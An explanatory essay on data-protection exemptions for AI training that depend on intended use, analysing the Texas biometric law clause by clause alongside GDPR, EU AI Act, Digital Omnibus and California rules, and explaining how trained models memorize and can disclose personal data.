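# Data exemptions based on intended use, and what trained AI models memorize and reveal

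## How a law can turn on purpose, and how a model is made from data

Data protection laws set out what companies must do before they collect or use information about people. Some of these laws exempt companies from those duties while they use the data for a particular purpose, but the duties apply again if the purpose changes. Since 2025, legislators in Texas, South Korea and Japan have loosened data rules in this way for training artificial intelligence (AI) models. The Texas exemption is the simplest. Under the Texas Legislature's *Chapter 503. Biometric Identifiers*, a company normally needs consent to capture someone's voiceprint or face geometry for a commercial purpose, but since January 2026 AI training has been exempt unless someone uses or deploys a system to identify a specific individual.

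Suppose a company wants to build a general image model, which draws pictures from written descriptions. To train it, the company downloads a very large number of captioned photographs from the public web. One shows a woman finishing a charity race. The organizers posted it with her name in the caption, and she may not know that it is online. The company isn't interested in who she is. It wants a model that can draw runners, and a photograph of any other runner would have worked as well.

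In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion pairs of images and text from the web. To protect privacy, its curators ran a face detector over the images, and the download script blurs every detected face unless the person downloading switches the blurring off. Hong and colleagues estimate that the detector still missed at least 100 million images of real faces, and that at least 136,000 images show people's résumés. The curators had not looked for any of this material, but collecting web data at that scale brings it in anyway.

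### From photographs to weights

A trained model is a large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers in that function. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a report on how developers train such models, gives a toy version. A firm wants to predict its sales from its advertising, and starts with the guess that sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000. It compares the predictions with past figures, takes the average squared error, and changes the two numbers to make the error smaller, arriving perhaps at 50 × advertising + 7,500. Those two numbers are the weights. A modern image model can have billions of them, but training sets them in much the same way:

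1. The developer's software gives every weight a random value, so the first outputs are meaningless.
2. It takes a batch of captioned photographs and adds random noise to each, like static on a screen.
3. From the noisy picture and the caption, the model computes an estimate of the noise.
4. The software measures how far the estimate is from the noise it really added, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.
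5. It repeats this with further batches until the estimates are good.

This is how diffusion models, a popular design for images, are trained. Once trained, the model can start from pure noise and a caption and remove the noise until a new picture remains. Language models are trained in the same loop, except that they predict the next piece of a text.

The company can now delete the photographs and keep only the weights. The runner's picture is not stored in its own place among them. It changed many weights slightly, and so did billions of other pictures, each adding to the earlier changes. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, contrast this with a text file, whose particular 1s and 0s one can point to. That is generally impossible with a model, and they stress that developers are not hiding how to do it, because developers don't know either. This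 matters to the runner because, as *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) explains, rights to see, correct or erase personal data are hard to exercise when there is no separate record to open.

Yet a model can sometimes reproduce a single record from its training data. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so "Harry" might lead to "Potter" or "Truman". Usually many continuations are possible, but for some passages in the training data, one continuation has nearly all the probability. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a loaded die that lands on three 95 percent of the time. Anyone who supplies the opening words of such a passage will very likely get the rest. Researchers call this memorization. In an earlier article, which the U.S. Copyright Office quotes, Cooper, a computer scientist, and the law professor James Grimmelmann write that the patterns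 a model learns can be highly abstract, highly specific or anything in between, and that at the specific end "the pattern *is* the memorized training data". Repetition is one of the things that make memorization more likely. If four hundred websites carried the runner's photograph with the same caption, training would repeatedly adjust the weights toward that picture, and her name alone might be enough to make the model reproduce it.

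A model can memorize its training data without its developer wanting it to. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, distinguishes the "objective" of training, which is the mathematical function that the software optimizes, from the developer's "goal", which nobody can write as a formula. A diffusion model's objective is to reconstruct its training images, while the goal, as Carlini puts it, is "very much the opposite". OpenAI told the Copyright Office that memorization is rare and "a bug, not a feature". If we take that at face value, asking about the developer's aims will not reveal memorization.

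Lawyers disagree about whether a model's weights are personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority says that large language models do not store personal data. On that view, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers the training and the inputs and outputs of a system, but people have no rights against the model itself. Nolte, Finck and Meding argue that a language model is personal data if someone could extract memorized personal data from it by means reasonably likely to be used. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), which sets out the dispute, also describes Arga e Lima's position that the answer depends on who holds the model. It can be anonymous for a party without reasonable means of extraction, but presumably not for a better equipped one.

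A model is also different from the product built around it. A chatbot or image service usually has filters that can block an output, so a memorized passage may be stored in the weights and never reach a customer. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published, can run it without those filters. A product can also reveal information that its model doesn't hold, for example by searching the web for a name. The "memory" feature of many chatbots keeps notes about a user outside the weights, where they can be found and deleted.

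### Four kinds of disclosure

People often say that a model "leaks" personal data. The word covers four different events.

| What comes out | Example | Must the person have been in the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| A training record, reproduced | Someone types the runner's name, and the image model draws her race photograph almost exactly as it appeared on the web. | Yes |
| The fact that a person was in the data | An outsider sees how confidently a hospital's model handles a man's file, and works out that the file was in the training set and that he was therefore a patient. | Yes |
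| A person's identity in new material | A shopkeeper uses a model to match a face on last week's camera footage to a named portrait, neither of which was in the training data. | No |
| A fact that was never in the data | A user pastes in a stranger's posts about meals and appointments, and gets back the correct guess that the stranger has diabetes. | No |

The top two rows are technically called extraction and membership inference, and the bottom row is often called attribute inference. KC and colleagues point out that the evidence also differs. Extraction leaves the repeated text as proof, while membership inference yields only a statistical comparison between records inside and outside the training data. A correct guess about someone's health is even harder to use as evidence, because it looks much like the general skill that training is supposed to produce.

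The right-hand column matters for remedies. If the company removes the runner's photograph before training, the model cannot reproduce it or reveal that it was in the data. Removing it does much less to prevent recognition, since a model that has learned from many other faces may be able to compare two new pictures of her face. It also does much less to prevent inference, which draws on what people in general are like. A legal condition about identifying individuals, such as the Texas one, most plainly describes recognition. It fits a reproduced medical record less well, because the person who typed the prompt may already have known the name and wanted the rest of the record.

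### What brings a data law into play

A legislature can attach duties to an act, to a purpose or to a capability.

If a law is triggered by collection, the company's duties begin when it gathers the data. Texas, for example, generally requires notice and consent before "capturing" a biometric identifier, regardless of what the company later builds. Such a rule is comparatively easy to apply because collection happens at a definite time, but it treats the maker of a drawing tool and the maker of a face search engine alike.

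A purpose trigger separates those two. The GDPR's general rule of this type, purpose limitation, requires organizations to collect personal data for specified purposes and bars them from processing it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. For the company with the image model, the outcome would depend on what the photographs were for.

With a capability trigger, someone has to examine the finished model. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, takes a similar approach when it considers whether an AI model counts as anonymous. KC and colleagues report that the assessment must consider how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model or obtain it through queries. The company's good intentions would not help it if someone obtained the runner's photograph this way. But the result of the assessment can change after release,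 when somebody finds a new way to query the same weights.

Statutes can require both a state of mind and a capability in the same rule. In the version before the Texas Senate in May 2025, H.B. 149, the bill that created the Texas exemption, also contained a ban on "intentionally" developing or distributing a system "capable of" sexual conversation while imitating a child, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025).

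### Why legislators exempt AI training

An exemption removes an activity from a law that would otherwise cover it. It can be unconditional, or it can lapse if a condition is not met, so that the ordinary duties apply again. A legislature can also keep the activity under the law and relax one duty, such as the duty to get consent, in exchange for other safeguards.

South Korea chose that last course in August 2026, and its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), explained why. Under the existing law, a company that had lawfully collected data for one purpose needed new consent or another legal basis to train a model on it. Otherwise it had to remove or disguise the identities, which can make the data less useful for training. But developers need good data from many sources, and they need it quickly. The PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed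 at the National Assembly* (2026) explicitly links the change to national competitiveness and says the regulator will review and oversee such uses.

Japan's legislators gave more weight to low risk. A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) describes a new exception, due to take effect by July 2028, that lets a business share personal data with others without consent for "statistical creation", which includes AI training, if the risk to individuals is low. The word "statistical" implies that the output describes people in aggregate rather than any one person. Developers want this from training, but a model's weights may also contain information about particular people.

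A third reason is that nobody can sort the data perfectly, as the faces missed in CommonPool show. The European Commission has proposed an exception to the GDPR for sensitive data, such as health information, that ends up in AI datasets unintentionally. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, developers would have to try to avoid such data and remove any that remained, unless removal took disproportionate effort.

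The Texas legislators wanted both to encourage AI development and to protect privacy. Their official statement of aims mentions testimony that unchecked AI systems "may inadvertently compromise data privacy". An exemption that depends on purpose fits poorly with that concern, because inadvertent harm is not anyone's purpose.

### Intent, stated purpose and use

"Purpose" can mean what the developer intended the model for, even if they told no one. It can also mean the purpose the developer states in a license, privacy notice or product documentation, or the model's actual use, which other people often decide. A developer trains the model, a deployer offers it in a product, and a user asks it questions, and each may have a different purpose.

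CommonPool's curators stated that they meant the dataset for academic research and did not condone its use to train deployed models, but they released it under a license that allows commercial use. Hong and colleagues could not establish whether any well-known commercial model was trained on it. However, the makers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen all disclosed that they had trained on parts of its predecessor, LAION-5B, whose creators advised against using it in deployed systems without careful study.

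The laws differ on which of the three counts. H.B. 149 forbids developing an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" and adds that unequal results alone are not enough to prove that intent, so a violation depends on state of mind. Japan's exception limits those who receive data to the publicly disclosed scope, which makes the stated purpose binding. The Texas biometric exemption depends on how a system is "used or deployed". Another bill in the Texas Legislature, which did not become law in that form, was based instead on whether the training itself was "performed for the purpose of" identifying someone. For government bodies, the Texas Legislature did adopt a rule that includes development, covering anyone who would "develop or deploy" a system for identification.

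Suppose the company publishes the weights of its image model, and a stranger uses them to identify the runner by face. The company never intended this use and its license forbids it, but the model can still do it. The question is whether a developer's intent can be a sound legal category in such a case. The answer depends partly on the facts about how readily models built for other purposes do each of the four things in the table. It also depends on legal questions about whose purpose should count, how anyone could prove it, and who should be responsible for what a model can do when nobody intended it.

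## The Texas exemption for AI training, clause by clause

Texas has regulated the commercial capture of biometric identifiers since April 2009. The rules are in section 503.001 of the state's Business and Commerce Code, *Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier*, which lawyers call CUBI. Four clauses of H.B. 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, matter here: (e)(2) on AI training, (e)(3) on security, (b-1) on images found online and (f) on later uses of training data.

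### What the law requires without the exemption

The duty to give notice and get consent applies only to capture "for a commercial purpose", a phrase the Legislature did not define. *New Texas AI Law Affects Collection and Use of Biometric Identifiers*, a client note from the law firm Frost Brown Todd, treats any business purpose as commercial as a precaution.

While the company holds the identifier, it may not sell, lease or disclose it, except in a few cases such as a financial transaction that the person requested or a police warrant. It must protect the identifier with reasonable care, and at least as well as its other confidential information. It must destroy the identifier within a reasonable time, and no later than a year after the purpose for collecting it expires. If an employer collected fingerprints for security, the law presumes that the purpose expires when the employee leaves.

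Each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000, which only the attorney general can seek. The section has no rule for counting violations. If a court counted each person separately, a dataset with the face measurements of 10,000 Texans could bring a penalty of up to $250 million. Companies take the law seriously, partly because Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle a suit over Facebook's face recognition. According to the Security Industry Association's *Groundbreaking Texas AI Law Also Brings Needed Clarity* (2025), some suppliers had kept security products out of Texas because they could not tell what the law covered.

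### What the training exemption covers

Subsection (e)(2) exempts the "training, processing, or storage" of biometric identifiers if that work is part of "developing, training, evaluating, disseminating, or otherwise offering" AI models or systems. Because the list covers release as well as development, a company that publishes its weights can also rely on the exemption. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* defines AI systems broadly, to include any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as content or predictions. That definition covers face-matching programs as well as chatbots.

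Alston & Bird, another law firm, describes the clause as an exemption from notice and consent. But the wording is "This section does not apply", so the clause also removes the limits on sale and the duties to protect and destroy the data. While the exemption lasts, a developer can store a million face measurements for training, and section 503.001 does not require it to protect or delete them. Other laws may impose such duties, including the state's general privacy act of 2023, which also covers biometric data.

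The list in (e)(2) does not include the word "capture", although the duty to get consent applies to capturing. On a strict reading, a company would still need consent to take a voiceprint, and only then could it train on it freely. That reading would defeat much of the point of the exemption. It also fits poorly with subsection (f), which restores certain duties for identifiers "captured for the purpose of training" and would not need to if all the duties had applied from the start. Alston & Bird assumes in its summary that the exemption removes the consent duty. This is probably the better reading, but a court would have to infer it.

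The exemption has one condition. It fails if someone uses or deploys a system "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual".

The word "purpose" means that identifying someone by accident does not end the exemption. If an image model redraws the runner's photograph with her name on her race bib, it has revealed who she is, but the user may only have wanted a picture of a runner. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* omits the word and says the exemption lasts "unless the system is used to uniquely identify someone". Taken literally, that wording would also end the exemption in some accidental cases.

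The condition covers only "uniquely identifying" a person, so the developer of a system that estimates age or mood from a face keeps the exemption. Unlocking a phone by face is harder to classify. The phone verifies that the face matches its owner's but does not search for a name among many people, and the section has no definition that settles whether verification counts as identifying.

The phrase "a specific individual" raises a similar difficulty for face search engines, because the seller has nobody particular in mind, though each customer usually does. If sellers could avoid the condition for that reason, it would hardly ever apply, so a court would probably look at what the product is for. Testing is also hard to classify. Subsection (e)(2) exempts "evaluating" a system, but the normal way to evaluate a face matcher is to have it identify people whose names the tester already knows.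 The tester could argue that the purpose was to measure errors.

### How the condition moved from training to use

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, who wrote H.B. 149, also proposed a training exemption in another bill, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3755*. S.B. 2490 had the same wording. H.B. 149 contained no such exemption when Capriglione filed it in March 2025, according to the copy in the AGORA archive of AI laws, *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025). A House committee added one in April, in the version published as the Texas Legislature's *Texas House Bill HB149* (2025), and a Senate committee rewrote the exemption in May.

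| Version | When training loses the exemption | Later use of the data that restores some duties |
|---|---|---|
| H.B. 3755 and S.B. 2490, as filed | The developer performs the AI work or training in order to identify a specific individual | "Another and separate" commercial purpose |
| H.B. 149, as filed | No training exemption | No provision |
| H.B. 149, House version | The developer performs the training, processing or storage in order to identify a specific individual | Any commercial purpose |
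| H.B. 149, Senate version and final law | Someone uses or deploys a system in order to identify a specific individual | A commercial purpose outside subsection (e) |

Suppose a start-up is training a face search engine on photographs from the web and has not released it. Under the House wording, the start-up's aim would probably have disqualified it from the exemption as soon as training began. But it could have argued that it was not yet trying to identify "a specific individual", because training teaches a model to compare faces in general. Under the final wording, it can rely on the exemption while it trains, since nobody has used or deployed a system to identify anyone, but it will have difficulty when it launches the search engine.

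The change could instead take the exemption away from the company with the drawing model. The company had no interest in who the runner was, so under the House wording its training would have stayed exempt whatever happened later. Now the exemption may depend on what somebody else does with the model years afterwards.

WilmerHale's *Texas Enacts New AI Law* (2025) observes that almost all of the prohibitions in H.B. 149 require intent. The Senate's change kept a purpose test in the training exemption but moved it from the purpose of the training to the purpose of a use or deployment, which outsiders can more often observe. As a result, a developer can no longer be sure when it trains a model that the exemption will last.

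The new wording first appears in the Texas Legislature's *Committee Substitute for H.B. No. 149* (2025), which the committee approved by 11 votes to none. The reason for the change is harder to establish. The Senate Research Center's analysis of the rewritten bill restates the new condition without explaining it. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025) for the Senate hearing on May 1 includes TechNet (which represents technology companies), the Texas Association of Business, and Clearview AI, whose face search engine police forces use. All three appeared "on" the bill, meaning neither for nor against it. The list gives only names and positions, so it does not show whether any of them asked for the new wording.

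### Security, fraud and crime

The Senate committee also added subsection (e)(3). It exempts the "development or deployment" of an AI model or system to prevent, detect or respond to fraud, harassment, security incidents or "any other illegal activity", to protect the integrity of a system, or to investigate or prosecute the people responsible for such acts.

The exemption in (e)(3) can apply even when a system identifies someone. Suppose a shop's cameras recognize people it has banned for theft. The shop cannot use (e)(2) because it is identifying specific individuals, but (e)(3) covers it. The firm that built the system can also rely on (e)(3) if its own purpose in developing the system was to prevent theft.

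The Security Industry Association openly supported this clause. It argues that a consent rule is unworkable for security, which is plausible, since a burglar will not agree to a face scan. One Texas county had asked the attorney general whether a school district's supplier could provide certain security features. Biometric Update's *Texas and Colorado Take Diverging Paths on Biometric Privacy* lists door access, emergency response and school safety among the uses that can now go ahead.

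The clause covers more than those examples. "Any other illegal activity" has no threshold of seriousness, so it could include littering. Clause (e)(3) also does not limit where the faces come from. A company could build a search engine from race photographs, including the runner's, and sell it to detectives without asking anyone in the pictures. If it later sold the same engine to a dating site that wanted to look up its members, (e)(3) would not cover that deployment. The original development might still be exempt, because the company did develop the engine for investigations.

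### Photographs found online

Outside the exemptions, a company that collects faces from the web needs consent. Under subsection (b-1), an image's presence on the internet does not by itself count as consent "unless the image or other media was made publicly available by the individual" whose identifiers it contains.

The race organizers posted the runner's photograph, so a face search company could not cite the web page as evidence that she had consented. If she had posted the picture on her own public profile, the company could try to make that argument. Alston & Bird reads the clause as exempting identifiers that people publish themselves. But the text only removes one argument against consent for self-posted pictures, without stating that posting a picture is consent. The House version had no such exception, so it would have treated pictures the same regardless of who posted them.

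Perkins Coie's *Texas Enacts Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* points out that the statute does not define what counts as making an image publicly available. If someone shares a picture with 300 followers on a locked account and one of them reposts it, the picture might or might not count. In a group photograph, the answer differs by face, because the person who posted it can make only her own identifiers publicly available under (b-1).

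None of this affects a developer who can rely on (e)(2) or (e)(3), because the section, including (b-1), does not apply where either of those clauses does. The company with the drawing model can therefore train on the runner's photograph no matter who posted it.

### When the training data finds another use

Subsection (f) covers identifiers that a company captured to train AI and "subsequently used for a commercial purpose not described by Subsection (e)". If a company measured faces for training and later sold the measurements to a sunglasses maker, it would become subject to the section's provisions for the "possession and destruction" of identifiers, and to the penalties.

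According to the Security Industry Association, the consent requirement applies, along with those for notice and destruction, if a company later deploys the technology for identification outside the exempt purposes. Frost Brown Todd likewise describes later commercial uses as "governed by CUBI", without limiting this to particular duties.

The wording favors a narrower reading. The duties of a person who "possesses" an identifier are in subsection (c), which restricts sale and requires protection and destruction. The consent requirement is in subsection (b), and (f) does not refer to it. Consent must also come before capture, so a company that already holds the data can no longer comply with that duty. On the narrow reading, the company could not sell the measurements to the sunglasses maker, but it could use them to design its own sunglasses if it protected them and destroyed them on time.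 On the broad reading, it would already have broken the law by capturing them without consent.

Subsection (e)(2) has its own condition for identification. Once someone uses a system to identify a specific individual, the exemption fails and the whole section seems to apply, including the consent duty. If so, (f) mainly governs other commercial uses, such as the sunglasses. But if (f) also governs identification, the consent duty still does not apply. The phrase "not described by Subsection (e)" does not settle which reading is right, because (e)(2) does describe identification, but only as the use it does not protect.

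### Whose use ends the exemption, and from when

The condition in (e)(2) refers to "a system" but does not specify who must be using it. Law firms' client summaries differ on this point, mostly without noting it.

Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) describes the exemption as one for training systems "to be used for purposes other than identifying individuals". That sounds like a test of the developer's plans, close to the House version. Perkins Coie writes of systems "that are not used to uniquely identify individuals", which makes the test depend on actual use and could include use by someone unconnected to the developer. Inside Privacy's *Texas Enacts AI Consumer Protection Law* changes "a system" to "the system", which ties the condition to the system for which the developer used the biometric data. The statute's "a system" could also include a product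 that another company builds on the same weights.

These are one-line summaries, not full legal opinions, but their differences matter. Suppose a stranger downloads the drawing model's weights and adapts them to recognize the runner. The company would keep its exemption under Skadden's wording but might lose it under Perkins Coie's, even though it forbade this use and may not know that it has happened. A court could also apply the condition to each person separately and count the stranger's use only against the stranger. That would be fairer to the company, but (e)(2) does not explicitly provide for it.

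The text also leaves open what happens to training that is already finished. Suppose a company trained a system in 2026, when it did not need consent, and someone uses the system to identify people in 2028. The exemption may end only from then on, so that the company must start protecting and destroying any identifiers it still has. Or the condition might fail for the training as a whole, which would make the 2026 capture unlawful after the fact. The company could not correct this, and could face a penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation. Courts tend to be reluctant to punish conduct that was lawful when it took place, but the "unless" clause sets no time limit.

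### A face in the weights

All these duties concern a "biometric identifier", which for faces means a "record of hand or face geometry". The definition doesn't list ordinary photographs, so a company might argue that it captures an identifier only when software measures a face, and that a drawing model trained on plain photographs never needed the exemption. Subsection (b-1) weakens this argument because it refers to images "containing" biometric identifiers. Section 503.001 does not exclude photographs or data generated from them, whereas H.B. 149's rule on identification by government bodies excludes both from its definition of "biometric data".

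If the exemption fails after the company has deleted its photographs and measurements, only the model's weights are left. Whether they hold a "record" of the runner's face depends on what the word means. If a record is something a person can find and read, the weights are unlikely to qualify, because nobody can point to the part that came from her picture. If it is anything from which someone can recover the shape of her face, a model that reproduces her photograph on request might qualify, while one that learned only what runners look like would not. Europe has a similar dispute over whether weights are personal data, but the Texas definition is about geometry and was in force long before such image models existed.

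Destruction would then be difficult. The company could delete the whole model, or train a new one without her picture, at great expense. It could try to alter the weights so they no longer produce her face, but the section sets no standard for whether that worked. If the company had published the weights, it could not recall other people's copies.

The deadline is also uncertain. A company must destroy an identifier within a year after "the purpose for collecting" it expires. If that purpose was to train one model, it arguably expires when training ends. A company that collected the data to develop AI products in general could argue that the purpose lasts as long as the company is in business.

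### How Texas can enforce it

The attorney general can sue under section 503.001 itself and may also be able to sue under the new AI chapter that H.B. 149 created. That chapter's rule on biometric identification by government bodies includes a sentence providing that a violation of section 503.001 "is a violation of this section". The sentence itself is not limited to government agencies, but Alston & Bird reads it as applying only to them, like the rest of the rule. Frost Brown Todd warns companies of fines from $2,000 to $200,000, which are the amounts in the AI chapter.

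A developer whose model someone else has misused has protections under the AI chapter that section 503.001 does not provide. In a suit under the AI chapter, a defendant is not liable just because "another person uses" its system in a prohibited way. The attorney general must also give 60 days' notice, and the company can avoid the suit by curing the violation in that time. The attorney general cannot seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. The penalties can be higher under the AI chapter, at $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure, compared with a maximum of $25,000 under section 503.001. Skadden's note lists the protection against other people's misuse among the act's safe harbors. The company with the drawing model could not count on that protection if the attorney general sued under section 503.001 alone.

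No agency has the task of filling the gaps by regulation. The Senate Research Center identified only one rulemaking power in the House-passed bill, which lets the Department of Information Resources make rules for a program in which companies can test AI systems. While the bill was pending, the Texas Civil Justice League's *AI Legislation Heads for Senate Floor* complained that the act would produce "no rules, just one-off lawsuits". The training exemption is open to that complaint, since a company may not learn whose use counts, or what it would have to destroy, until the attorney general sues somebody.

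## Other laws that turn on intended use

Europe, California, India and Japan also have data rules that depend on what someone wants the data for. Their wording differs from the Texas exemption in small ways that would often change the outcome for the company with the drawing model.

### Two biometric wordings in the GDPR

The GDPR defines biometric data by whether it can identify a person, regardless of its intended use, but restricts it according to the purpose of the processing. Under Article 4(14), biometric data results from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical or behavioral characteristics, and must "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. Article 9(1) prohibits processing sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, but it covers biometric data only when an organization processes it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying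 a natural person".

A company can therefore hold biometric data without coming under the prohibition. For example, the prohibition does not apply to an animation studio that measures its actors' faces precisely enough to tell them apart but uses the measurements only to animate cartoon characters. It would apply if the studio later used the same measurements to check who enters the building.

A photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means "allowing the unique identification or authentication" of a person, according to recital 51, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the GDPR. The runner's photograph is therefore probably outside the biometric rule while the company trains its drawing model. But this helps the company much less than the Texas exemption would, because the photograph is still personal data. The company needs a legal basis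 for using it and must respect her other rights under the GDPR.

The word "authentication" also makes clear that, in Europe, unlocking a phone by face involves biometric data, even though the phone only compares one face with another. Texas left this question open. The European Commission has proposed an exception for such checks when the person keeps sole control of the data. The exception would hardly be needed if Article 9(1) did not cover these checks.

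The test in Article 9(1) applies to each act of processing and depends on the purpose of the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data. A stranger who downloads the model and identifies the runner becomes a controller with a restricted purpose, but that does not change the purpose for which the developer trained the model years earlier.

Purpose matters much less for other kinds of sensitive data. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies whether or not a company was trying to obtain sensitive information. Suppose the race caption mentions that the runner was raising money for the clinic that treated her cancer. The company has then collected health data, although it only wanted pictures of runners.

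### The ban on scraping faces

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases through the untargeted scraping of facial images" from the internet or security cameras. The article does not mention image generators, but the European Commission discussed them in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices.

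The guidelines exclude systems that collect large numbers of faces to build models that "generate new images about fictitious persons". The Commission reasons that such systems would not lead to the recognition of real people. The company with the drawing model could therefore scrape race photographs without breaking this ban, though the GDPR would still apply.

This reason is a prediction about what the model can do, and the guidelines do not require the developer to test it. If the model reproduces the runner's photograph, the person in the image is not fictitious. The prediction would also be wrong if someone could use the model to match faces.

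Elsewhere, the same guidelines use a capability test: a database qualifies if it can be used for face recognition, even if that is not its only purpose. A developer that keeps its scraped faces in a searchable collection could therefore fall under the ban, even if it only wanted them for training. One way to reconcile the two passages is to read the exclusion as covering the model and the collection needed to train it, but not a searchable face database the developer also keeps. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a judge could interpret the ban differently.

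### Wanted and unwanted sensitive data in the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed two sets of amendments, both called the Digital Omnibus. One amends the AI Act and has been in force since July 27, 2026. The other amends the GDPR and is still a proposal. Both include a rule on AI and sensitive data.

Article 4a of the AI Act amendment allows the deliberate use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, for example to check whether a hiring tool rejects more applicants from one ethnic group. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, explains that Article 4a extends an older exception for high-risk systems to other AI systems and to deployers, but still requires the use to be "strictly necessary".

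The GDPR proposal concerns sensitive data that a developer does not want, such as the caption about the runner's cancer. A new Article 9(2)(k) would lift the prohibition on processing such data for "processing in the context of the development and operation of an AI system" or model. Under the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), an early negotiating draft, developers would have to avoid or remove the data where they can. If removal would take disproportionate effort, for instance because the model has memorized the data and would need re-engineering, they would instead have to keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties.

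Under recital 33 of that draft, the exception does not apply if the developer needs the sensitive data for its purpose. The Texas exemption is almost the reverse, since it covers face measurements that a developer collected deliberately for training. The company with the drawing model could use the European exception for the caption if it had tried to filter out such material, but a company that deliberately collected medical records to train a diagnostic model could not. A developer that publishes its weights could hardly meet the last condition, because it no longer controls the filters.

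### Legitimate interests and the Council's reversal

A company also needs a legal basis for using personal data that is not sensitive. AI developers often rely on "legitimate interests", which do not require consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted its final guidance on this basis, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on November 10, 2026. The guidance lists three conditions. The company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The company should assess all three conditions before it starts using the data.

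The Commission's proposed Article 88c would confirm that a company may rely on legitimate interests, "where appropriate", when it needs personal data in the context of developing and operating AI. It would also give people an "unconditional right to object".

The words "in the context of" are broader than "for the purpose of" and cover a face search engine as well as a drawing tool, though Article 9(1) would still restrict biometric identification. In comments to the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws, Latvia's government objected that special rules for AI undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) argues that Article 88c would change little, because companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people in the data.

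The governments first rejected Article 88c and later revived it. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they opposed the article in their compromise text of April 15, 2026. According to Barczentewicz, by May 21 they had moved most of its content to a recital, without the unconditional right to object. The May text also narrowed Article 9(2)(k) to "incidental and residual" data and excluded what people type into a prompt. Barczentewicz, whose research center had supported the Commission's AI provisions, regretted that developers had lost a clear legal basis and the public had lost the stronger right to object.

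In September the teachers' union federation ETUCE protested against a leaked draft from Ireland, which was then chairing the negotiations. According to ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), the draft contained a new version of the article, now called 88bis. On October 21 the governments agreed on their negotiating position, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position includes Article 88bis and keeps the narrower exception for sensitive data, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

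The privacy group noyb objects that the agreed text makes AI processing automatically lawful. noyb's *AI* (2026) adds that the text's safeguards only refer to duties that already apply. The second criticism is well founded. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, while the new text refers to the GDPR's ordinary right, under which a company can sometimes refuse an objection. The first is harder to accept because, as KIberblick notes, the balancing test still applies. Article 88bis may still encourage regulators and courts to apply that test in developers' favor.

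None of this is law as of December 2026. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. It must then negotiate with the governments. For now, developers must follow the existing GDPR. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) confirm that purpose limitation applies to companies that scrape the web for training data.

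### California's change from "can be" to "is"

California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 originally defined biometric information as bodily or behavioral characteristics that "can be used" to establish someone's identity. In 2020, voters approved an initiative that replaced "can be used" with "is used or is intended to be used", effective January 2023.

The change was incomplete because the definition still lists examples, including pictures of a face from which a template such as a faceprint "can be extracted". Almost any clear photograph of a face meets that description. A company could argue that the list only illustrates the main definition, so a photograph counts only if someone uses or intends to use it to establish identity. The runner could answer that the voters kept the words "can be extracted" and that those words must have some effect.

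The answer could decide whether the Act protects her photograph. The Act generally excludes publicly available information, but the exclusion does not cover biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge. If her race photograph is biometric information, the company cannot rely on the exclusion. Otherwise, the company may be free to use the photograph, depending on how it became public.

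The Act has a second purpose test for biometric information. Such information counts as "sensitive", which gives people additional rights, when a business processes it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a consumer". The GDPR's wording is similar.

For trained models, however, California has added a capability test. Since January 2025, the Act has stated that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". This test does not depend on the developer's intentions. The drawing company could have no biometric information under the 2023 definition but still hold personal information in its weights if the model can reproduce the runner's name and picture.

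### Promises not to re-identify

California also exempts "deidentified" data, meaning data nobody can reasonably link to a particular person. To qualify, the business must also take reasonable measures to prevent re-identification, "publicly commit" to not attempting it, and contractually require anyone who receives the data to follow the same rules. The business may try to re-identify the data only to check whether its deidentification method worked. The Texas privacy act of 2023 has a similar rule.

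A hospital can remove names from its records, but someone with enough other information may still recognize a patient by age, postcode and date of admission. Removing enough detail to prevent this could make the records useless for research. A promise not to identify patients, made by everyone who holds the data, reduces the risk without changing the data.

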